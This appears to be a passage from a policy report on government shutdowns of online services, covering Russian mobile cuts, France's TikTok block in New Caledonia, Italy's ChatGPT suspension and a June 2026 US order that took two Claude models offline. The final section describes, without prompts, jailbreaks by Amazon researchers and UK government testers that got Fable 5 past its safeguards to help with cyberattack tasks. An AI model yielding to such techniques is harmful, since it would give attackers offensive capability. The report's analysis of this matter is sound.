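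The list also divides potential opponents of a shutdown. Yandex and Ozon have influence in Moscow, but they have less reason to object if customers can still reach them and perhaps not their competitors. A small firm outside the list loses its customers and lacks that influence. An AI suspension order that exempted banks and large companies would similarly spare those best able to contest it.

Some evidence fits the argument. Kommersant published figures from the firm Vigo showing that connections in approved-list mode rose by 31% in the federal district around Moscow. The earlier cuts had blocked everything, but mobile traffic fell sharply only in 2026, after the list was introduced. Officials' reasons also became more speculative. Top10VPN reports that governments in 2025 increasingly cited security concerns when there was no protest, election or exam, with Russia the main example. A resident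 of Vologda said service did not always return when a drone alert ended.

Na Svyazi's monthly count of shutdowns rose from 69 in May 2025 to 2,099 in July, before the approved list existed, so the list cannot have caused the surge. The count did not rise after the list was introduced either, averaging about 1,800 from August to December. This contradicts the strongest version of the argument, but not a weaker one in which narrower tools make shutdowns last longer and spread further.

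Even that has other possible explanations. Ukraine was attacking Russia with drones throughout, and a government at war would probably have restricted mobile networks with or without a list. Officials may also be restricting more because improved technology lets them. A law on the "sovereign internet" had required operators to install equipment that lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, analyse and filter traffic. Finally, a project that depends on user reports will find more shutdowns as more people hear of it, which explains part of the rise in recorded incidents but not the fall in Sbermobile's traffic.

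Opinion polls suggest that the shutdowns did the Kremlin little political harm at first. Russian Election Monitor cites surveys by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, in which Vladimir Putin's approval was 86% in May 2025 and 85% in December, after thousands of shutdowns. The share of Russians who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell from 73% to 67% over those months, and then to 55% by April 2026. The steeper fall came after the government blocked WhatsApp and Moscow lost mobile internet in March, for nearly a week according to Antoniuk or almost the whole month according to CNews. Prices and taxes were also rising, and people in a wartime autocracy may not tell pollsters what they think. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if shutdowns do the Kremlin little political harm in the provinces but more in the capital.

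Governments do not always use shutdowns more often when they can make them narrower. During school exams in 2025, Jordan blocked only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time, from a few cell towers near exam centres. This spared everyone else in Jordan, but the disruption was too small for Top10VPN to include in its yearly totals. If such orders became much more frequent, those totals would not show the increase.

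A government that has narrower tools may still shut down the internet almost entirely. Iran already had approved sites, levels of access that varied by user group, and domestic messaging apps. But when protests over inflation threatened the government, it cut off nearly the whole country from 8 January 2026, at an estimated cost of $37.4 million a day. At that rate, six days cost more than all of Iran's shutdowns in 2025. Millions were still cut off in March, according to Rosson and Anthonio.

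In January 2026, Uganda's government restored internet access after a four-day election blackout but kept social media blocked. Eco-Business reported that these blocks had cost an estimated additional $8.6 million within days.

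## France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia

Democratic governments also block services during unrest. In May 2024 France blocked TikTok for two weeks in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific with about 270,000 people. Access Now's *First-time culprit* describes this as the first shutdown on record by a current member of the European Union. Of all the network cases, this one most resembles the suspension of a single AI service, because the government blocked one service in an emergency and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, later ruled on whether the block was proportionate.

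### How the government blocked TikTok

Riots broke out on 13 May over a reform that would have let more people of European and Polynesian descent vote in the territory's elections. Independence supporters feared it would weaken the indigenous Kanak people, who make up 41% of the population. Armed groups put up roadblocks and attacked public buildings and shops, and prisoners mutinied in Nouméa, the capital. The Conseil d'État's first ruling on the block, *Association « La Quadrature du Net » et autres* (2024), reports six dead and more than 170 injured by 23 May.

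Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided on 14 May to block TikTok, and the government declared a state of emergency the next day. Only one operator had to carry out the block, because the state-run Office des postes et télécommunications is the territory's sole internet provider. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, applied to have the block annulled. Its *Requête introductive d'instance* (2024) cites measurements from test devices in New Caledonia showing that by the morning of 16 May, Paris time, the operator was answering some requests for tiktok.com with a dummy address. People in the territory reported that the app still opened but their feeds were empty.

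Falsifying names in this way is quick, but as the Internet Society (2026) points out, it cannot target a particular page or file. As with X in Pakistan, only the platform itself could have acted more narrowly. The government argued in court that it had no way to ask TikTok to remove posts or suspend accounts. TikTok said it had received no removal request.

Attal published no order, and the official explanation changed. On 16 May his office told the press that he had banned TikTok because of foreign interference and disinformation, and mentioned that the app's parent company was Chinese. In court the government argued instead that rioters had used TikTok to organise violence. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* adds that the government's own unit for detecting foreign interference had found no disinformation operation on the platform. It also reports that officials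 admitted at the hearing that they chose TikTok because the rioters were young, like its typical users. La Quadrature was a party to the case, so its account of the hearing is not neutral.

The legal basis also emerged only in court. Attal had relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War. It allows the government to exceed its normal powers in a grave crisis. Lawyers and journalists had assumed that the government was relying on the state-of-emergency law of 1955, which lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism.

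### The refusal of urgent relief

La Quadrature, the Ligue des droits de l'homme (Human Rights League) and three individuals asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the block. TikTok did not join them. La Quadrature cites a press report that the company had agreed with the government not to sue.

The applicants used an emergency procedure in which a single judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours. The judge can suspend a measure if the matter is urgent and the measure is a serious and clearly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom. The first applications arrived on 17 May, and on 23 May the judge rejected them all for lack of urgency, without deciding whether the block was lawful.

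The applicants had argued that blocking a major platform was enough to make their case urgent. The Conseil d'État judge replied that an infringement of a freedom was not enough, and that they had to show why they needed relief immediately. The block affected only TikTok, and other social media, newspapers, television and radio remained available. The government said the block had already helped to reduce tensions and promised to lift it as soon as the disturbances ended.

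On this reasoning, narrower orders are harder to get suspended quickly. That makes some sense, since a person who lost TikTok could still post on Instagram. La Quadrature objected that social networks are not interchangeable because users cannot take their followers with them. AI chatbot users have no followers to lose, so a judge might refuse urgent relief even more readily when a rival's model is available.

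The evidence of danger was weak. The government submitted about twenty undated TikTok screenshots. According to La Quadrature, most showed or criticised events, and none called for violence. Nobody had good evidence on whether the block helped, either. Access Now considers it clear that the block did not prevent violence, because seven people had died since 13 May, but several of them died on 14 and 15 May, before the block could have had much effect.

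### The annulment of 1 April 2025

The applicants also brought an ordinary case, and this time they won. The Conseil d'État held in *Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net* (2025) that the government may normally interrupt an online service only where the law provides for it. In exceptional circumstances, it may do so without such a law, but only temporarily and on three conditions.

| Condition for a complete block | Finding on the TikTok order |
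|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances make it indispensable | Met. The riots were exceptionally serious, and posts inciting violence were spreading very quickly on TikTok |
| No less restrictive technical measure is immediately available | Met when Attal took the decision |
| It lasts no longer than officials need to find and apply a less restrictive measure | Not met. The block had no end date and depended only on whether the disorder continued |

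The order's duration therefore made it unlawful. Attal could lawfully have blocked all of TikTok at first, but only for the time needed to arrange a narrower measure. The judges suggested blocking certain functions, possibly with TikTok's help. They attributed the rapid spread of violent posts to TikTok's algorithms, so an obvious option was to turn off recommendations in New Caledonia and let people see only the accounts they already followed.

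In May 2024 the urgent-relief judge treated the government's promise to lift the block when the disorder ended as a sign that the block was temporary. Ten months later the full court, which was answering a different legal question, found the block disproportionate because the end of the disorder was the only limit on its duration.

Under this rule, a complete block may last only as long as the search for alternatives takes, even if the danger lasts longer. This gives officials a reason to start that search at once, which a fixed limit such as India's 15 days does not. The rule would suit an AI service whose developer needs a few days to separate a dangerous function from the rest.

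The ruling's weakness is that it leaves unclear how long a block may last. The judges objected to the terms of the decision to block TikTok without deciding whether two weeks was too long, so a future government could promise to lift a block once it finds an alternative and then search slowly. They also accepted that no lesser measure was immediately available, but did not discuss TikTok's statement that nobody had asked it to remove anything. They did not examine whether the block had reduced the violence, since it was enough that people's use of TikTok was likely to make the situation worse.

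The government lost the case, but the ruling gave it a broad power to block online services. As heise online's *Without a law* points out, neither the government nor the judges found a basis for the block in ordinary law. Parliament had allowed emergency blocks of services that promote terrorism, and the applicants argued that this ruled out blocks for other reasons. The judges rejected that argument, as Pakistan's Supreme Court had rejected a similar one in the CM Pak case. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the decision could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. The doctrine isn't limited to social networks, so a French government could presumably use it against an AI service too, regardless of the powers EU law gives the European Commission over AI models.

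### The Strasbourg cases on collateral blocking

France must also comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The court has considered several blocks that affected much more than their targets.

In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block of one website for allegedly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, which led to the European Court of Human Rights case *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). The website ran on Google Sites, a service for building and hosting web pages. The telecom authority said it could block the website only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the next day the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published academic work on an unrelated Google site, lost access to it. He asked the Turkish court to limit the block to the website named in the original order, but it refused, again citing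 the authority's advice. He still could not reach his site in April 2012, a year after prosecutors had dropped the original case.

The Strasbourg judges found that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him €7,500 in damages. They held that a site may be blocked before a trial only if the law ensures "tight control over the scope of bans" and effective review by a court. The Turkish judges should have checked for themselves whether a narrower block was possible and weighed the harm to everyone else who used Google Sites. If an AI developer or a ministry told a judge that the only way to stop one dangerous use was to take the whole model offline, the judge would have to check that claim independently under *Yıldırım*.

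*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) deals with who may challenge a block. Turkey blocked YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 because of ten videos, and its courts told three law academics that they could not challenge the order because they were not parties to the case. The government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the block had not affected them directly. The court ruled in the academics' favour because they had YouTube accounts, used them actively for their work and had no equivalent service. It had earlier rejected a complaint from a man who only listened to music on two blocked sites, since he could easily find music elsewhere. Under this approach, a researcher who had built tools around one AI model would have a better claim than a casual user with several other chatbots available.

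In *Cengiz*, the Turkish government argued that it had blocked the entire site because it had no equipment for filtering individual pages on foreign sites. The judges found a violation because no Turkish statute allowed this, and did not decide whether the block was proportionate. A government can meet such an objection by passing a law, as Turkey had already done in March 2015, before the judgment. That law expressly permitted blocking an entire website where it was technically impossible to block only the offending content.

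A later ruling makes that kind of law harder to defend. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the Russian authorities had blocked the IP address of a site of folk stories about cannabis, which also cut off a publishing news site on the same server. The European Court of Human Rights held that a block must strictly target the illegal content, whatever technique the authorities use. It also criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to assess the side effects beforehand, although a free online tool would have listed the other sites at that address. An organisation that intervened in the case calculated that 97% of the 6.5 million sites and pages blocked in Russia in June 2017 were blocked only as a side effect of blocking others.

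None of these cases involved a riot, so they do not settle whether the French rule is compatible with the convention. But the requirement of clear rules in *Yıldırım* is a problem for the French rule. The Conseil d'État considered its doctrine established enough for people to foresee its use, yet it set out the conditions for blocking a social network only in 2025, a year after Attal had blocked TikTok.

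### Review after the block had ended

The government lifted the block on 29 May 2024, the day after the state of emergency ended in New Caledonia. The annulment came ten months later, when access had already been restored and Attal was no longer prime minister. The state had to pay €3,000 in legal costs to each of the three sets of applicants.

The ruling was quick for an ordinary case, which La Quadrature had expected to take one to two years. But the judge who could have ended the block did not examine its legality, and by the time other judges did, the block was over. An AI suspension lasting days or weeks would also end before most courts could give a full judgment, so officials who expect this have little reason to fear losing.

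A late judgment still has some value. Unlike the Lahore High Court in the case of X, the French judges ruled even though the block was over, so the next prime minister who wants to block a network will know that the order needs a time limit. India's Supreme Court likewise set rules in *Anuradha Bhasin* without restoring service. But *Kharitonov* requires a remedy that prevents a violation, stops it or provides adequate redress, and €3,000 in legal costs provides no redress to TikTok users who did not sue.

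Faster review would help only if the judge had to examine the block's scope. Turkish law gave judges 24 hours to approve or reject a prosecutor's urgent block, but the courts themselves ordered the broad blocks of Google Sites and YouTube without asking whether narrower ones would work. France could improve its review by presuming urgency whenever the government blocks an entire service, as the applicants proposed. Under that rule, the emergency judge would have had to consider whether the TikTok block was lawful while it was still in force.

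### No measured cost

The Conseil d'État listed freedom of trade among the rights that such a block restricts, but neither of its rulings includes an estimate of economic loss, and no study appears to have measured the loss. TechRadar mentions New Caledonia among the TikTok blocks in Top10VPN's survey for 2024. Any figure from that survey would be an accounting estimate. For illustration, if the territory produces $10 billion a year, West's formula for a service block gives a 14-day loss of about $2.2 million.

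Measuring the actual loss would be difficult because riots, roadblocks and a curfew disrupted business in the same two weeks. Some people probably lost income. A trader who sold to followers on TikTok, for example, could hardly have moved them all to another network in that time. Nobody seems to have counted these traders.

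## Blocks of AI chatbots by Italy in 2023 and by others since

Several groups of economists have measured what Italy lost when it went without ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, though nobody measured what New Caledonia lost without TikTok. The Italian order restricted the use of personal data, and ChatGPT became unavailable as a result, even though the order didn't require anyone to block it.

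### What the Garante ordered

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately and would remain in force until OpenAI complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

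The Garante had several objections, which it restated in a later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. ChatGPT also gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's president adopted the order alone, as a matter of urgency, and that the other members ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order never explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for the full board. OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier.

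### Why ChatGPT left Italy and how it returned

A chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in or types a message, so OpenAI could hardly have obeyed the order immediately while still serving Italians. Disobeying risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. On 31 March the company blocked every visitor with an Italian IP address (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*), so Italian telecom operators did not have to do anything.

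The withdrawal addressed only some of the Garante's objections. It stopped OpenAI from collecting new data from most users in Italy, and it kept out most Italian children. But OpenAI had already trained the model on data about Italians, and someone in Paris could still ask it about a person in Milan and get a false answer. On those objections, the withdrawal mainly put pressure on the company, much like Pakistan's block of X.

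In Italy, OpenAI responded quickly, perhaps because the Garante specified what it had to do. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* notice, the authority would suspend the restriction if OpenAI met its demands by 30 April. These covered the privacy notice, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for using personal data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form for Europeans to refuse the use of their data in training. OpenAI had also introduced an age check.

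OpenAI could have made most of these changes while the service was running, so an order with a deadline and the threat of a fine might have passed the necessity step that an immediate stop failed. The Garante's best reply is that it had little other leverage over the company, which had no office in the EU at the time. Within days, Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said publicly that he hoped young people, companies and start-ups could use ChatGPT again as soon as possible. But the Garante is an independent authority, so this political pressure did not oblige it to withdraw the order.

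### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned to Italy. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public awareness campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

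The court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, one national authority leads each cross-border case, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European office. Ireland's regulator had by then become the lead authority for OpenAI, as *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

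The judgment concerned the fine and did not decide whether the 2023 suspension was lawful or proportionate. The emergency order, which one official signed, therefore had more practical effect than the fine, which took nineteen months to prepare and was overturned on appeal.

### The GitHub study

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of the harm from the suspension, a 50% fall in Italian programmers' output. Kreitmeir and Raschky used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and finished the paper before ChatGPT returned.

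The sample had 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. The two economists compared each user's activity on 3 and 4 April, the first two working days without ChatGPT, with activity on the same weekdays a week earlier. They then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This removes fixed differences between users and anything that affected all three countries equally.

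The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for others to download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity, including a count of all recorded actions, showed no significant change for these users. Users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Over the next three working days in the sample, the fall in releases was no longer detectable.

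The result is based on few events. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so it means roughly 12 of them published a release each day instead of 23. The margin of error allows for a fall of between about 10% and 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested four measures in two groups, and one significant result out of eight is weaker evidence than one from a single test.

They attribute the quick recovery to people getting around the block. To test this, they compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries with similar earlier trends. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, on a scale where 100 is the country's peak for the period. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by about 9.4% through unlisted entry points called bridges,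 but ordinary Tor use did not change significantly.

The search figures show that many Italians looked for a workaround, but not how many used one. The recovery has other possible explanations. A programmer with a nearly finished release may have waited two days to see whether ChatGPT would return, then published without it. Programmers could also have used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which kept working throughout. The fall itself may have been chance, since it rests on a dozen releases a day.

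### Two later analyses of the same block

In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which no longer reports the 50% fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) examined all four weeks.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
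| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time without ChatGPT | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Overall output | Releases down 50% in one group, no significant change in other measures | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Mixed | Output up | Largest loss of output |

In the 2024 paper, users who had joined GitHub since 2017 became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. More experienced users did slightly worse at closing issues, which are bug reports and requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517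 programming questions incorrectly. If that is the reason, the result is very weak evidence about the effects of losing a much more reliable model in 2026.

Bonabi and colleagues compared the four weeks without ChatGPT with the eight weeks before and the four weeks after. Users in Italy created fewer projects and contributed less code, a combined fall of 6.4%, and their measured use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

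The longer period makes this study a better guide to the losses from a month-long suspension. A programmer can spend the first week finishing work already under way, so a four-day study may miss most of the loss. However, Italy and Portugal had a public holiday on 25 April that France did not, which could explain part of the longer study's 6.4% gap. GitHub's public records also leave out the private code that most companies write, and they count contributions without measuring their value, so a programmer who makes fewer but better changes looks less productive.

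All three analyses study a tool that was only a few months old, when few firms had built it into their products and people still knew how to work without it.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in Europe. During the suspension, Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI, mainly information and professional services, did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Small and recently founded firms did about 7% worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

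The 9% is too large to be a measure of lost output. If a firm's shares trade at 15 times its annual profit, a whole month's profit is worth about 0.6% of its market value. Investors may have feared further restrictions on AI in Italy, and the exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Unrelated bad news about a few large technology companies could also have produced this pattern.

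The same economists' evidence on financial analysts is stronger, because they compared analysts covering the same company. Of 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms, about a third had Italian office phone numbers. During the suspension, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued a profit forecast fell by 10.9% relative to analysts abroad. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version, adds evidence about the cause. Detection software found less AI-written text in the Italian analysts' reports, and the number of forecasts fell most among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

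Analysts may have lost more than programmers because they had fewer ways to get around the block. Many open-source programmers work for themselves and can install a VPN in minutes. Bank employees often cannot, because their employers' security rules forbid it. If this explanation is right, the block did the most harm to employees who followed such rules.

In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. That is a lot to expect of an emergency order on the first day. The criticism is fairer for the Garante's second order, twelve days later, because by then the authority could have asked who was losing work.

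### Outages as natural experiments

AI services fail often, and these outages show what people do without them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during them, according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined small investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that their volume was 5.6% lower while ChatGPT was down. Both results show that people were using the chatbot to make decisions. The drop in volume does not measure what investors lost, since they could trade an hour later and some of the missing trades may have been bad ones.

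The most detailed recent evidence comes from cryptocurrency trading. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, recorded 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026, including 709 outages that lasted between an hour and a day and affected programmers who use AI models. Wu compared these with the activity of almost 9,000 accounts that profit from automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money. Ethereum records when traders release new programs and when their existing programs trade, which makes it possible to separate the effects of outages on building software from the effects on running it.

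| After an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic | Accounts releasing a new trading program, compared with the usual rate |
|---|---|
| Same day | 33% fewer |
| Next day | 18% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Two days later | 34% fewer |
| Three days later | 23% more, not statistically significant |
| All four days combined | 15% fewer |

Trading programs that were already running carried on as normal during outages. The number of arbitrage trades, which exploit small price differences, stayed within a few per cent of its usual level. A trading program has to react in a fraction of a second, and a language model takes several seconds to answer, so traders use AI to write the programs but not to run them. A company whose customer service depends on live answers from a model would lose that service immediately.

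The main result held only partly on a second network, Base. Releases there were unchanged when Wu counted outages at every AI developer, and fell only for some measures and some providers. The ledger also does not record who used which model or who switched to a rival. In another study that Wu cites, by contrast, customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept most of their extra speed when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

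Multiplying one day's loss from an outage by thirty is a risky way to estimate the loss from a month's suspension. Many programmers wait out an outage because they expect it to end soon. In a suspension lasting weeks they would switch to another model, which would reduce the daily loss. But the daily loss could also rise, because work that people can postpone for eight hours cannot wait for a month. Short outages are also so common that users have had some practice in coping with them. At least one of the 17 model developers in the register had a qualifying outage in about 14% of the hours Wu studied.

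Programmers now depend on AI far more than they did in 2023. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote about 4% of code contributions on GitHub in February 2026. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes how METR struggled to repeat an experiment on AI and productivity because many programmers would not agree to work without AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub users, estimates that successive generations of AI tools have raised the number of code contributions by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%.

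Those gains give a rough upper limit on the loss. If programmers lost every AI tool and immediately returned to their old output, contributions would fall by 64% and projects by a third. Suspending one company's model would reduce output much less if programmers had a good alternative.

### DeepSeek and Grok

At the start of 2025, the Garante again used the same legal tool, this time to limit the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. The app had been downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante (2026), the authority's report on its work in 2025. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an Italian firm could run a copy on its own servers without sending anything to China. An order about data could therefore address the privacy risk and leave the model available, at least to people with the skill and equipment to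 run it.

In early 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using its image generation to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The blocks covered the whole chatbot, so people who used Grok to translate a letter or fix a program lost it too. Turning off only image generation, or just the editing of photographs of real people, would have been a narrower measure, but only xAI could do that. The blocks also did not stop people abroad from making such images of Indonesians and Malaysians.

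## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

When Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia acted against chatbots, people in other countries could still use them. The US order of June 2026 made two models unavailable everywhere because their developer, Anthropic, removed them from its servers.

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that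 fewer dangerous ones would get through.

### From release to restoration

At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

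That night Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models remained available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its best public model until three days earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
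| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for a list of institutions and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms, and cloud resellers follow later |

The list of 26 June named more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone until Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It had been public for a little over three days before going offline for about 19 days.

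### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary and other officials to warn that Fable 5 had produced information useful for cyberattacks.

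The government's account comes mainly from an unnamed official and from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. The official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enough to make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

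Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic also objected to the process, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and on the basis of technical facts.

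Much of this comes from one party.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department sent the order | Both sides. A US official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose reporters saw a copy |
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Sacks, and in part the unnamed official. Anthropic denies having seen any jailbreak that led to a harmful result |
| The flaws Fable 5 found were minor | Anthropic, and one outside researcher who reviewed the findings |
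| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic only |
| Government testers consider the safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic only |
| Anthropic could not check nationality in time | Anthropic, though outside analysts find it credible |

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes the outside researcher as saying that Amazon's staff had asked the kind of questions "normal defenders would ask AI". This supports Anthropic's case, but one reviewer's opinion is not enough to establish how dangerous the technique might have been if others had used it.

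The claim about weaker models matters especially for proportionality. If it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have done the same work with Opus 4.8 on Saturday morning, and the suspension would have been unsuitable for its purpose as well as too broad.

There was some reason to worry about other techniques, though. Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote on 9 June that his team had needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer malicious questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. He called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials who knew of this might have feared that attackers would soon get the full abilities of Mythos 5 from the public model. But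 SiliconANGLE found no clear sign that the British tests had prompted the order.

The order may have had other motives. Semafor reported that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecom company. The administration was also already in a feud with Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The order could have been retaliation, though the feud does not prove it. India's rules require officials to state their reasons partly so that outsiders can test such suspicions, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons that outsiders could test.

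### How a limit on foreigners became a limit on everyone

On paper the order had a fairly narrow scope. It covered two models and left American citizens and permanent residents in the United States free to use them. It became a worldwide suspension in five steps:

1. The order made access depend on nationality, so Anthropic had to know the citizenship or residence status of every user.
2. It had no reliable way to check this in real time. An email address, a payment card and an IP address look much the same for a German student in Boston and an American in the next room.
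3. Many people used the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests on behalf of staff anywhere in the world. Anthropic might see only an American company's account.
4. The order took effect immediately, so there was no time to build a check or to ask business customers to certify who their users were.
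5. Mistakes could be crimes. If 10 million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable 5 and a new check had stopped 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would each have been a possible violation.

Turning off both models for everyone was the only option that carried no legal risk for Anthropic.

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

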